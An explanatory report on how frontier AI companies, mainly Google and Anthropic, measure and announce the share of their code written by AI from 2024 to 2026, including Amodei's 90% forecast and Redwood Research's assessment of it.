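# Published numbers on AI-written code and autonomous tool use inside frontier AI companies, 2024–2026

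## What is counted when a company says AI writes its code

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published figures on how much of their own software AI writes. The usual figure is the AI-written share, which is the percentage of new code, in lines or characters, that a company attributes to AI. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports a share of 50% of characters for Google's engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a share of more than 80% of the lines added to the company's codebase in May 2026. These percentages measure different things and do not cover research.

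People outside these companies follow the figures because the code includes software that trains and tests new AI models. If AI does more of that work, new models may arrive sooner, and the people in charge may understand less about how they were made. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses both possibilities and finds the existing evidence thin. Most of that evidence consists of scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which lean towards software engineering and may not reflect real work. A percentage from inside a company does concern real work, and it is one of the few public signs of how far AI is building AI, though the company chooses the definition.

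### From a request to merged code

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that some of a program's automated tests have started failing. The engineer opens a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. The message the engineer types, asking the agent to fix the tests, is one human turn.

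Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this request to show what an agent may do next. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each of these steps is a tool call, an action that an agent takes through software. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next action, so a single human turn can set off dozens of tool calls. The agent then hands the work back to the person. In the example in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a person who asked for a "like" button then checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. The whole exchange is a session, and its saved record is the transcript.

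How closely an engineer follows the agent's work depends partly on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones, and the engineer may not check the work until the end. Both modes produce the same AI-written share if the resulting lines are the same.

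So far the fix exists only in the engineer's working copy. To get it into the shared codebase, the engineer (or the agent, if asked) bundles the edits into a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for review. Google's counterpart is the "change list", which *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines as one self-contained change that has passed code review and entered the company's version control system. In review, someone other than the author reads the change and looks for mistakes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Once the change passes review, it is added to the shared codebase, and its lines are called merged code.

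A lot of code is thrown away once it has done its job. A researcher who wants to compare two ways of training a small model may have an agent write a script, run it once, look at the results and delete the script. Whether that script counts depends on the definition used, and the choice can greatly change the percentage of code attributed to AI.

### Where code sits in AI research

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models, including research on making them safe. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to list everything it involves in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used the same six phases to classify its own agents' work in *Research acceleration* (2026).

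Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at mathematics. Someone has to decide that this is worth the effort and computing time, and which of several ideas to try. Someone then designs an experiment to test the idea. In the next phase, which Epoch AI calls "Build", the team writes the code and puts together the data. It then runs the experiment and watches for crashes, which takes skill when the training run is large. The team analyses the results to check whether the model improved or whether some test questions leaked into the training data, and reports to colleagues. Someone must then decide whether to drop the idea, scale it up to a full-size model, or release the model that came out of it.

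Other sources divide the work differently. Chan and colleagues use four stages and treat coding as part of designing experiments. Anthropic uses two broad categories, engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In each of these schemes, writing code is one part of the job, though other parts, such as analysing results or monitoring a run, often take some code as well. AI could therefore write 100% of a company's code while people still made every choice about what to build and what to conclude. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, but that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale,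 pause or deploy a system. It said the amount of code its teams produce is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

Research autonomy is the extent to which AI chooses research questions, designs and runs experiments, and judges results without people. Chan and colleagues describe a range from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole process.

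Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). This distinction helps separate research autonomy from the share of code that AI writes. If a researcher hands over every execution decision but keeps every planning decision, AI writes all of the code and research autonomy is still low. If an AI system chose the experiments and people typed the code, which would be unusual, autonomy would be high and the AI-written share would be zero.

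### What goes into the fraction

The share is a simple fraction:

s = A / (A + H)

Here A is the amount of new code the company attributes to AI, and H is the amount it attributes to people, in the same unit and over the same period. The difficulty is deciding what to count in each.

Google has published its definitions in some detail. Chandra and Tabachnyk calculated their 50% by dividing the number of characters in accepted AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand. They left out copied and pasted text. Tabachnyk and colleagues later added pastes to the denominator if they were under 1,000 characters and not whole files. Over four weeks in March 2025, the AI-written share was 28.7% with these pastes included and 70.6% with pastes left out.

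Those two numbers imply that, of every 100 characters in the wider count, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, about 12 from typing and about 59 from pasting. AI's share of the code is therefore under a third if pasted text is counted and over two thirds if it is left out. Some of the pasted text may also have been written by AI. Anthropic recalls that its staff used early chatbots to generate short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Google's wider formula would add a snippet like that to the denominator but not to A.

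What a share of AI-written code means depends as much on the kind of tool as on the kind of text. Google's March 2025 figures come from autocomplete. The software guesses how the code continues from the cursor, and the engineer accepts or ignores the guess. An accepted suggestion added 62 characters on average, about one line. Tabachnyk and colleagues expect AI in software engineering to move from speeding up engineers, to carrying out single tasks under supervision, to handling the whole process from a product need to working software. They place their autocomplete at the very beginning of this progression. A tool that never carries out a task by itself can therefore reach a share of 70.6%. Coding agents with the same share would involve a different way of working, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

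Counting suggestions when engineers accept them also includes code they may delete a minute later. Counting merged lines avoids this, but a merged file doesn't reliably record who wrote each line, so the company has to reconstruct it. Anthropic describes one method in the documentation for a dashboard it offers to business customers. When a pull request merges, the software takes the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It then matches the lines against what Claude produced, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It excludes blank lines, lone brackets and automatically generated files. If a developer has rewritten Claude's code by more than 20%, the software doesn't attribute that code to Claude.

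Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate. The same dashboard has more generous measures. One is the number of lines that users accepted during sessions, including lines later deleted. Another is the percentage of pull requests that contain at least one line of Claude's code, so a 500-line pull request counts in full even if a person typed 499 of the lines.

In this kind of reconstruction, H can easily become a count of all lines not credited to AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the attribution behind its company-wide share has gaps, and that the lines it does not credit to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote. In a hypothetical case where 100 merged lines consist of 80 from AI, 10 from people and 10 from an ordinary code generator, the AI-written share is 80% with the generated lines in the denominator and 89% without them.

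The AI-written share also depends on whether the count includes code that people run and discard. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside assessment from October 2025, put the share of merged lines at Anthropic at roughly 50%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran only once, it put the share closer to 90%. These are rough estimates based on public remarks and private conversations with employees, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that the broader quantity is hard to measure. Both estimates describe the same company at the same time, so the gap of up to 40 points comes from the choice of denominator, and it is larger than most of the year-to-year changes that companies announce. Figures published without a definition therefore call for caution. One example is Google's 75% of new code in 2026, for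 which the blog post *Google's 75% AI-Generated Code Claim Hides the Real Shift* found no public account of what Google had measured.

### How the percentage behaves

Even with a settled definition, the AI share of code, s, is an awkward scale. The ratio of AI-written to human-written code is s / (1 − s), which rises slowly when s is small and very fast as s approaches 1.

| AI-written share | AI lines per human line | Total lines if people still write 100 |
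|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 |
| 75% | 3 | 400 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 10,000 |

If people keep writing the same amount of code, raising the AI share from 90% to 99% takes eleven times as much AI code. At shares this high, small attribution errors also have a large effect on the ratio of AI to human code. If the share is 90% and another five of every hundred lines are counted as AI-written instead of human-written, the share rises to 95% and the ratio rises from 9 to 19.

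The last column of the table also shows that AI's share of code can rise without anyone writing less. Suppose two companies each start with 100 human lines and 100 AI lines a day, and AI's share at both rises from 50% to 75%. At the first, people now write 50 lines and AI writes 150, so the total is unchanged and AI has taken over half of what people used to write. At the second, people still write 100 lines and AI writes 300, so AI has replaced no human code. The second company now has 200 extra lines a day, which might be valuable tests or charts of little use.

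Redwood Research argued that AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort, which raises the AI-written share while adding little to real output. It guessed that even at 90%, the engineers' productivity gain would be less than twofold. Anthropic's examples of extra work sound more useful, and include long-postponed repairs that engineers would otherwise not have made. The percentage alone cannot distinguish the two companies; that requires A and H as separate amounts and some idea of what the additional code is for.

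## Shares of AI-written code announced by Google and other companies

Google has announced a company-wide share of AI-written code several times since October 2024. The figure rose from about a quarter to three quarters over eighteen months. Two executives gave the numbers, mostly to investors, and neither explained how Google had calculated them.

### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said on Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call on 29 October 2024 that AI was helping Google's engineers move faster. He said that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by ..." and that engineers then review and accept it (Pichai, 2024). Investors had been waiting for a number like this. McKenna (2024) noted in Fortune the next day that some people accused technology companies of "blowing AI smoke" on earnings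 calls by praising the benefits of their AI spending without reporting any effect on productivity or savings.

On 24 April 2025, an analyst asked where Google was using generative AI internally and whether it could supplement the workforce. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai answered from memory that the last number was "like, 25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now "well over 30%".

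Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave the next two figures. On 29 October 2025, an analyst asked her where Alphabet could save money as its data centre costs grew. Her examples included slower growth in headcount, less office space and "nearly half of all code generated by AI" (*2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). On 4 February 2026, another analyst asked about savings, and she replied that "about 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", with engineers reviewing the result (*2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). At an investor conference a month later, she again mentioned the share as an example of cost control, but gave no number (Alphabet, 2026).

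Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, so its executives needed savings to point to. The figures for AI-written code may still be accurate, but Google chose when to release them and how to word them, and an analyst worried about depreciation is unlikely to ask what total the percentages are based on.

Pichai announced the highest figure on 22 April 2026, during Google's annual conference for cloud customers. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that AI generated 75% of all new code at Google, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. In a spoken version of the announcement, Pichai said "nearly 75%". Three months later, in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he gave no share of code but described how much faster one team expected to finish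 a project.

### Whether Google counted the same thing each time

News reports usually present these figures as one series. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* both list 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google probably didn't measure the same quantity all three times, so the figures may not show a steady climb.

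In June 2024, Google researchers Chandra and Tabachnyk published an autocomplete formula that leaves out pasted text and put AI's share at 50%. Four months later, Pichai announced "more than a quarter". His number probably had a larger denominator. If both numbers came from the same formula, AI's share of Google's code roughly halved while the company was adding AI features to its coding tools, which is much less likely.

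Google's company-wide figures may be based on the autocomplete team's later formula, which includes most pasted text. That formula gave 28.7% for March 2025, not far from the "more than a quarter" announced in October 2024 and the "well over 30%" announced in April 2025. Tools other than autocomplete could account for the remaining difference. By mid-2024, a Google tool that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings accounted for about 2% of code in the editor, and another tool helped engineers deal with more than 8% of reviewers' comments. The link to this formula is a guess based on the size of the numbers. Neither Pichai nor Ashkenazi tied a company-wide figure to either formula when announcing it.

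Even if the guess is right, the formula can't easily cover the later figures. It relies on an editor that logs each suggestion an engineer accepts and each character the engineer types. A coding agent may edit ten files while the engineer is away, with no individual suggestions to accept, so Google must have some other way of deciding which code to credit to AI. It might count merged lines from agent sessions, or whole changes that an agent submitted, and these could give quite different results.

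The April 2025 wording is also ambiguous. Code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" could mean only the accepted text, or every change in which an engineer accepted at least one suggestion, much like the pull-request measure on Anthropic's dashboard. On the second reading, if each change is 100 lines long and includes one accepted line, a figure of 30% could mean that AI wrote only 0.3% of the lines.

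Reporters who covered the call also disagreed on the unit. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that more than 30% of employees were accepting AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that AI helped write more than 30% of all code and that developers accepted suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. These figures measure a share of people, a share of code and a share of changes, respectively. Pichai probably didn't mean to introduce a new definition in an off-the-cuff answer, but that answer is the only source for the figure.

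Ashkenazi's answers also differ from each other. In October 2025 she said AI generated nearly half of the code, which could include autocomplete. In February 2026 she said agents wrote about half of it. Taken literally, this excludes autocomplete and means that agents alone had reached the level that all of Google's AI tools together had reached in October, and the total AI-written share must have been higher than 50%. But she may have been repeating the autumn figure in different words. Pichai's comparison in April supports that reading, because he dated the 50% to the autumn and not to February.

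### What a rise from 25% to 75% implies

If Google counted the same thing throughout, and people there kept writing as much code as before, its total output would have tripled between October 2024 and April 2026, and its AI-written code would have grown ninefold. For every 75 lines written by people, an AI share of 25% means 25 AI lines and 100 lines in total, a share of 50% means 75 and 150, and a share of 75% means 225 and 300. Most of this growth would be recent, since the total would have doubled between autumn 2025, when the share was 50%, and April 2026.

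Of course, people may be writing less. The ratio of human to AI lines went from 3:1 to 1:3, whatever happened to the total, and so

new total / old total = 3 × (new human lines / old human lines)

If engineers now write half as much code by hand, the total has grown by 50%. If they write a third as much, it hasn't grown at all. In January 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mainly because of coding agents, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). If Google's total had also grown by 30% while the AI-written share went from 25% to 75%, its engineers would be writing about 57% less code by hand. The comparison is loose, since Li didn't say that output meant lines of code. Still, 30% growth seems more plausible than a tripling, and it would mean that AI had mostly taken over work people used to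 do.

The same rise could also come from changes in what the fraction counts, most obviously pasted text. In Google's March 2025 data, leaving out pastes raises the AI share by about 42 points, which is most of the difference between Pichai's first and last figures. There is no sign that Google changed its formula this way, but agents could produce a similar effect without such a change. If agents had done all the pasting in March 2025, the company would have had the same code, but a count that credited agents with everything they inserted would have put the AI share at 88% (29% from accepted suggestions plus 59% from pasting).

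Large mechanical projects can also raise the share of AI-written code without changing anyone's daily work. If people and AI each write 100 lines in a quarter, AI's share is 50%. If agents then add 200 lines by converting an old program to a new library, AI has written 300 of 400 lines, or 75%. Google was doing such projects in 2026, but it hasn't published how much of its new code they account for.

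The developers of Google's autocomplete also tried to raise the AI-written share, which they used as their measure of impact, while keeping the acceptance rate steady as a rough check on quality and annoyance. In 2024, engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three quarters of a second. Aiming for a higher share is a sensible way to improve autocomplete, but longer suggestions that engineers accept just as often will raise the share even if they save little time because there is more to read. Chandra and Tabachnyk called the percentage of new characters a "rough measure of impact" and observed that the author of code was increasingly becoming its reviewer. An earlier Google Research post, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, had treated the effect on productivity as an open question that counts of accepted suggestions didn't settle.

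AI's role in Google's coding has almost certainly grown a lot since 2024. Agents that edit many files at once have gone from a minor part of the work to a normal one, and a change in how Google defines AI-written code could not plausibly have hidden a decline. The size of the growth is much less certain, and nobody outside Google can tell from the announced percentages whether the company is producing more software.

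### How much the figure covers

Pichai's percentages apply to "all new code at Google", which includes Search, YouTube, Android, Maps and internal systems. MediaPost's *EU Watchdog Eyes Google Agentic* (2026) described the 75% as covering the code behind many of Google's applications, from cloud to advertising services. Code from Google DeepMind, the AI research arm that develops the Gemini models, is only one part of the total.

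If that part is small, readers can infer almost nothing about it from the company-wide figure. Suppose the Gemini teams produce 5% of Google's new code (an invented number). Google would reach 75% if AI wrote none of their code and 79% of the rest, or if AI wrote all of their code and 74% of the rest. Any share in between is also consistent with the 75% figure.

The Gemini teams might well be above the average, since they know the models best and can try new ones first. They might also be below it, if experimental research code is harder to hand over to AI than routine product code. Google's engineers generally code with Gemini, but some staff at Google DeepMind may also use Anthropic's Claude Code, as The Decoder noted, citing Business Insider. It is unclear whether Google's count would include code that Claude writes.

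This limits what we can learn about research autonomy from the series. A company could have AI write nearly all the code for its advertising products without speeding up its AI research much, except where the two share infrastructure. Pichai did say in April 2026 that Google was extending its use of agents across the whole development cycle, "from experimentation, to testing, to evals". Evals are tests of what a model can do, so this is the part of the announcement closest to research, but he gave no figure for it.

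### The migration done six times faster

Along with the 75% figure, Pichai described a code migration that Google engineers had recently completed with agents working as planners, orchestrators and coders. A migration moves existing software to a new language, library or system, usually without changing its behaviour. Pichai called this one particularly complex and said the engineers and agents finished it six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

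The "six times" figure is hard to interpret because accounts of the baseline differ. Pichai compared the project with what Google could have done a year earlier, while IT Brief UK reported a comparison with engineers working alone a year earlier. Google's engineers already had AI tools by spring 2025, so a comparison with engineers working alone would credit the new agents with some earlier improvement. In either case, the slower time is an estimate, because Google carried out this migration only once. Semafor called the time comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check".

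A project that finishes sooner also doesn't necessarily save labour in the same proportion. Suppose a migration would have taken four engineers twelve months, or 48 engineer-months, and engineers working with agents finished it in two months. If there were four engineers, they spent eight engineer-months, a sixfold saving. If Google assigned twelve because the project was a showcase, they spent 24 engineer-months, and the saving was only twofold. Pichai gave neither the number of engineers nor the length of the project.

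The example still shows what kind of work agents can do. In 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk saw only initial evidence that AI could automate larger tasks, such as taking a bug from diagnosis to a finished fix, and suggested the field needed benchmarks for jobs like migrations. Two years later Google was using a team of agents on a real migration. But migrations suit agents unusually well. Unlike a researcher choosing the next experiment, an agent doing a migration works toward a result people have already decided on and can check its work against the old program's behaviour.

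Pichai gave a similar example in July 2026. He said a Chrome browser team using Google's agent platform Antigravity was "on track" to fit a two-year timeline into three months through refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The work was unfinished, so the eightfold speed-up compares one forecast with another. Google also offers Antigravity to other developers, and Pichai used the example in a passage about its popularity.

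### Statements from other companies

Other companies have made statements that sound like Google's, but most of them count something else.

| Company | Speaker and date | Statement | Unit | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive, April 2025 | Software wrote perhaps 20–30% | Code in repositories | Microsoft, loosely stated |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer, 2025 | AI will generate 95% within five years | Forecast share of code | All code, not only Microsoft's |
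| Meta | Internal target for 2026 | 65% of engineers should use AI for more than 75% of their committed code | Engineers | Meta's engineers |
| Snap | Company statement, 2026 | AI generates 65% | New code | Snap |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive, October 2025 | Codex users write almost all new code | Code by people who use the tool | OpenAI |

Nadella gave his estimate on stage at a Meta event, in conversation with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Taken literally, it covers all the code in Microsoft's repositories, including code written long before AI tools existed. A given percentage is much harder to reach on that measure than as a share of new code. If a company's codebase grows by a tenth in a year and AI writes three quarters of the addition, AI has written only about 7% of the codebase by the end of the year. AI is unlikely to have written 20% to 30% of all Microsoft's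 code by early 2025, so Nadella probably meant recent code or was including older kinds of automatic code generation. Scott's 95% is a prediction about the whole industry, made around the same time as the forecasts by Anthropic's leaders.

Meta's target needs the most care, because its 75% looks like Google's. Semafor wrote that Meta was targeting "similar levels by midyear". But Meta's 75% is a threshold that an individual engineer has to pass, and the target is for 65% of engineers to pass it. If all engineers commit the same amount of code (that is, save the same amount to the project's version history), the lowest AI-written share consistent with the target is

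0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 49%

Meta could meet its target with engineers using AI for only 49% of the company's code, if 65% of them just reach the threshold and the others don't use AI at all. It would also meet the target if agents wrote all of its code. The minimum share written by AI may be lower than 49%, because engineers can use AI for code without having it write all of that code. Setting a target can also change how engineers work. An engineer slightly below the threshold can reach it by asking an agent for edits that would have been quicker to type.

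Li's 30% increase in output per engineer is more useful for judging how much AI has changed the work, though she didn't define output. According to Axios, she also said that "power users" had increased their output by 80% in a year. Those users may already have been speeding up for other reasons, so the 80% doesn't measure what AI would do for everyone else. Both increases are below the twofold gain that Redwood Research treated as an upper limit even at a company where AI writes 90% of the code. They are also far below the tripling that Google's percentages would imply if its engineers were still writing as much code themselves as before.

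A much larger part of the engineering at OpenAI concerns AI itself, so its statement may be more relevant to AI research. Altman made the statement at OpenAI's developer conference, and it again refers to people who use the tool. An engineer who has Codex write one function and types everything else is a Codex user, and all of that engineer's code falls under "almost all new code". The statement shows that hardly anyone who wrote code at OpenAI in October 2025 was still working without Codex, but Codex itself could have written anywhere from 10% to 90% of the code.

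## Anthropic leaders' forecasts and how they turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant, and people have argued ever since about whether he was right.

### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview before an audience of foreign-policy specialists. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the council's president, Michael Froman, asked him about jobs, and whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income. Amodei used programming as his example. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He was more cautious about the period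 after that, saying that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

The first half is a prediction that Amodei considered more likely than not to come true, since he said "I think we'll be there", and its outer deadline was 10 September 2025. In the second half he said only that something may happen. Someone could truthfully say that about an event they gave a 20% chance, so the absence of fully AI-written code in March 2026 wouldn't prove him wrong. He gave no probability for either half, but in the same interview he put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" on a much broader expectation, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

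In Amodei's forecast, "the code" could mean Anthropic's, its customers' or everyone's. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside the company, but he was answering a question about the whole labour market. Three days later, Fortune (2025) used the widest reading and wrote that AI would soon be writing 90% of "all the code produced". The caption under Amodei's photograph also omitted his "may" and said AI would be writing all code within a year.

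He was clearer about what programmers would still have to do: specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's code, and judge whether a design was secure. While those tasks remained, he expected programmers to become more productive, though he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too. The forecast therefore didn't imply that 90% of programmers would be out of work by September, and even if AI wrote all the code, people would still have made the planning decisions.

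### The later statements

In September 2025, as the six months in his forecast ran out, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". That range runs from just over two AI-written lines per human-written line to nine. He added that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The published criticism that month was about the share of code, though some people may have made the mistake he described.

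The best-known exchange took place in October 2025 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Amodei told Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive, that some people considered the prediction wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff started to ask whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, you know, not uniformly."

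The reply changes the claim a great deal. For example, if AI writes 90% of the code on a third of the teams and 40% on the rest, and all teams produce the same amount, AI writes about 57% of the company's code. News reports mostly repeated the first answer and omitted the second, as in The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* did mention teams, but it changed "many" to "most" and added that Claude had raised team productivity roughly tenfold.

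Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, went further, though at first he spoke only about his own work. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he counted 259 pull requests in thirty days and said Claude Code had written every line. Those changes added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. The software therefore grew by only about 2,000 lines, but an AI-written share based on added lines would have counted all 40,000.

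In January 2026 Cherny said he no longer made even small edits by hand, and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, also reports a company spokesperson's figures of 70% to 90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code's own software. Cherny can speak reliably about his own work, but as head of the Claude Code team he is hardly a typical engineer, so the spokesperson's figure is the safer one for the whole company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, by June 2026 Cherny was describing Claude Code as "100% written by Claude Code", with a person still approving the changes.

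Mike Krieger, who runs the company's Labs group, said something similar on 3 February 2026: "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing" (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*). He also said that "Claude is now writing Claude", but he was talking about product code and the checks that let staff trust it, not about the model designing its successor. His figure covers only "most products", and product code may exclude much of the software that Anthropic uses to train and test models.

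Amodei himself looked back on the forecast early in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, objected that compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) already write all the lines of software in a sense, without anyone calling software engineering automated. Amodei agreed. He said the 90% had happened "at least at some places", Anthropic among them, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then listed several stronger ones:

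1. AI writes 100% of the lines.
2. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
3. AI does 100% of today's tasks, while engineers move on to new, higher-level work.
4. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expected companies to move through these stages very fast. All of the stages concern software engineering, and a company could reach the third while people still chose every research question. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it was closer to eleven, which makes the delay look shorter than it was.

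### Greenblatt's assessment

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the October 2025 Redwood Research assessment in direct response to the Dreamforce exchange. He read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic, which he considered the charitable interpretation. Some readers weren't sure it was charitable, and one expected AI to write a smaller share of the code at a company that builds AI than at companies with simpler projects.

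Greenblatt also specified what code he was counting, which Amodei had not done. He included code from the kind of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges. He included code that no one would have bothered to write before, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment, so a large amount of such code would have counted in Amodei's favour.

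Redwood Research's 50% figure for merged lines uses this definition. It is a company-wide average, and a minority of teams were around 90%. For the wider count that includes one-off scripts, Greenblatt's estimate was "probably closer to 90% than 50%", which means above 70%.

Much of Greenblatt's evidence is private. The public sources he lists are Amodei's three statements and a remark by an Anthropic employee at a conference called The Curve, who claimed 90%. Everything Anthropic's people had said in public since the forecast pointed to a share of 70% or more, so his figure of 50% must come mainly from what he describes as private discussions with Anthropic employees. He doesn't say how many discussions there were or what data those employees had seen, so outsiders can't check the figure. Still, a share of about half in October 2025 could plausibly have grown into the 70–90% that the spokesperson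 gave in January.

Greenblatt also tried to calculate how wrong Amodei had been. He took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median guess was about four and a half months, and that he would have given the event a 65% chance of happening within six. That leaves a 35% chance for what actually happened. Forecasters often compare such predictions in bits, where one bit means that one person gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did:

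advantage in bits = log₂(p₁ / p₂)

Someone who had given a 70% chance to "not within six months" would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1 bit. Greenblatt, who had expected the forecast to fail, guessed that he would have won by slightly more. One bit is a small margin, about as much evidence as a single coin toss. By this measure, Amodei was overconfident, but his forecast was far from absurd.

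Greenblatt was more critical of what Amodei said afterwards. A careful reader of the Dreamforce exchange could get roughly the right idea, but Amodei had said "absolutely true" about something Greenblatt considered false, and never clearly corrected it. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't trust Amodei's off-the-cuff statements much, even on simple factual questions. He said he would believe a precise figure in a system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a new model, because system cards have more safeguards against false statements.

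### From 90% of lines to a speed-up

Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would mean a less than twofold gain, partly because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. He also pointed out that Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as they can to test their own product and learn how to use it, which raises the share without saving much time. One reader of the post thought his guess was much too low, arguing that developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so AI writing 90% of merged code should mean a speed-up of at least fourfold.

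A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let f be the fraction of an engineer's time that used to go into writing code, and suppose AI now does 90% of that writing while everything else takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.9f)

If writing code took half of the engineer's time, the speed-up is 1.8 times. A fourfold speed-up requires that writing code took 83% of the time and that instructing the AI and checking its work took none. The tenfold gain reported from Dreamforce requires an engineer who did nothing but write code. Engineers also spend time on design, discussion, review and waiting for tests to finish, so Greenblatt's guess seems closer to the truth for the kind of work they were already doing. This calculation leaves out the value of work that nobody would have done without AI, which could be considerable.

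Another difficulty is that the remaining 10% of lines may contain most of the hard work. One reader who replied to the Redwood Research post had heard this from an Anthropic employee. Another suggested that a company could reach 90% if AI wrote all of nine straightforward web apps while people wrote most of one codebase of valuable algorithms by hand. A third said that Claude wrote over 90% of his code, but compared it to a heavily automated keyboard under close supervision. He estimated that perhaps 10% of the time it did something interesting by itself that was good enough to use without heavy rewriting.

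### Whether the forecast came true

The outcome is different for each of the three groups of code Amodei could have meant.

| Whose code | Share at the deadline, 10 September 2025 | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | Probably about half | Spring 2026 at the earliest |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Probably above 70% | Probably between October 2025 and early 2026 |
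| All professional software | Far below 90% | No good evidence that it had by spring 2026 |

Amodei's 90% forecast missed its deadline by at least half a year for merged code at Anthropic. Anthropic put the AI-written share at more than 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, and would presumably have said so if it had passed 90%. The count tends to understate the share, which might already have been close to 90% with automatically generated code left out. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Greenblatt's estimate was much closer than Amodei's, but may still have been slightly early.

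Anthropic explained in June 2026 that its leaders' public estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experiments. If those count, Amodei's claim at Dreamforce may have been accurate or only slightly premature, and his forecast came true within a few months of the deadline. But nobody has published a count of the scripts that Anthropic's staff run and throw away, so the date depends on insiders' impressions. Amodei also didn't mention scripts in his original forecast or in his exchange with Benioff. Anthropic's definition deserves some suspicion because it came fifteen months after the forecast and makes the forecast look better, even if it is what Amodei had in mind all along.

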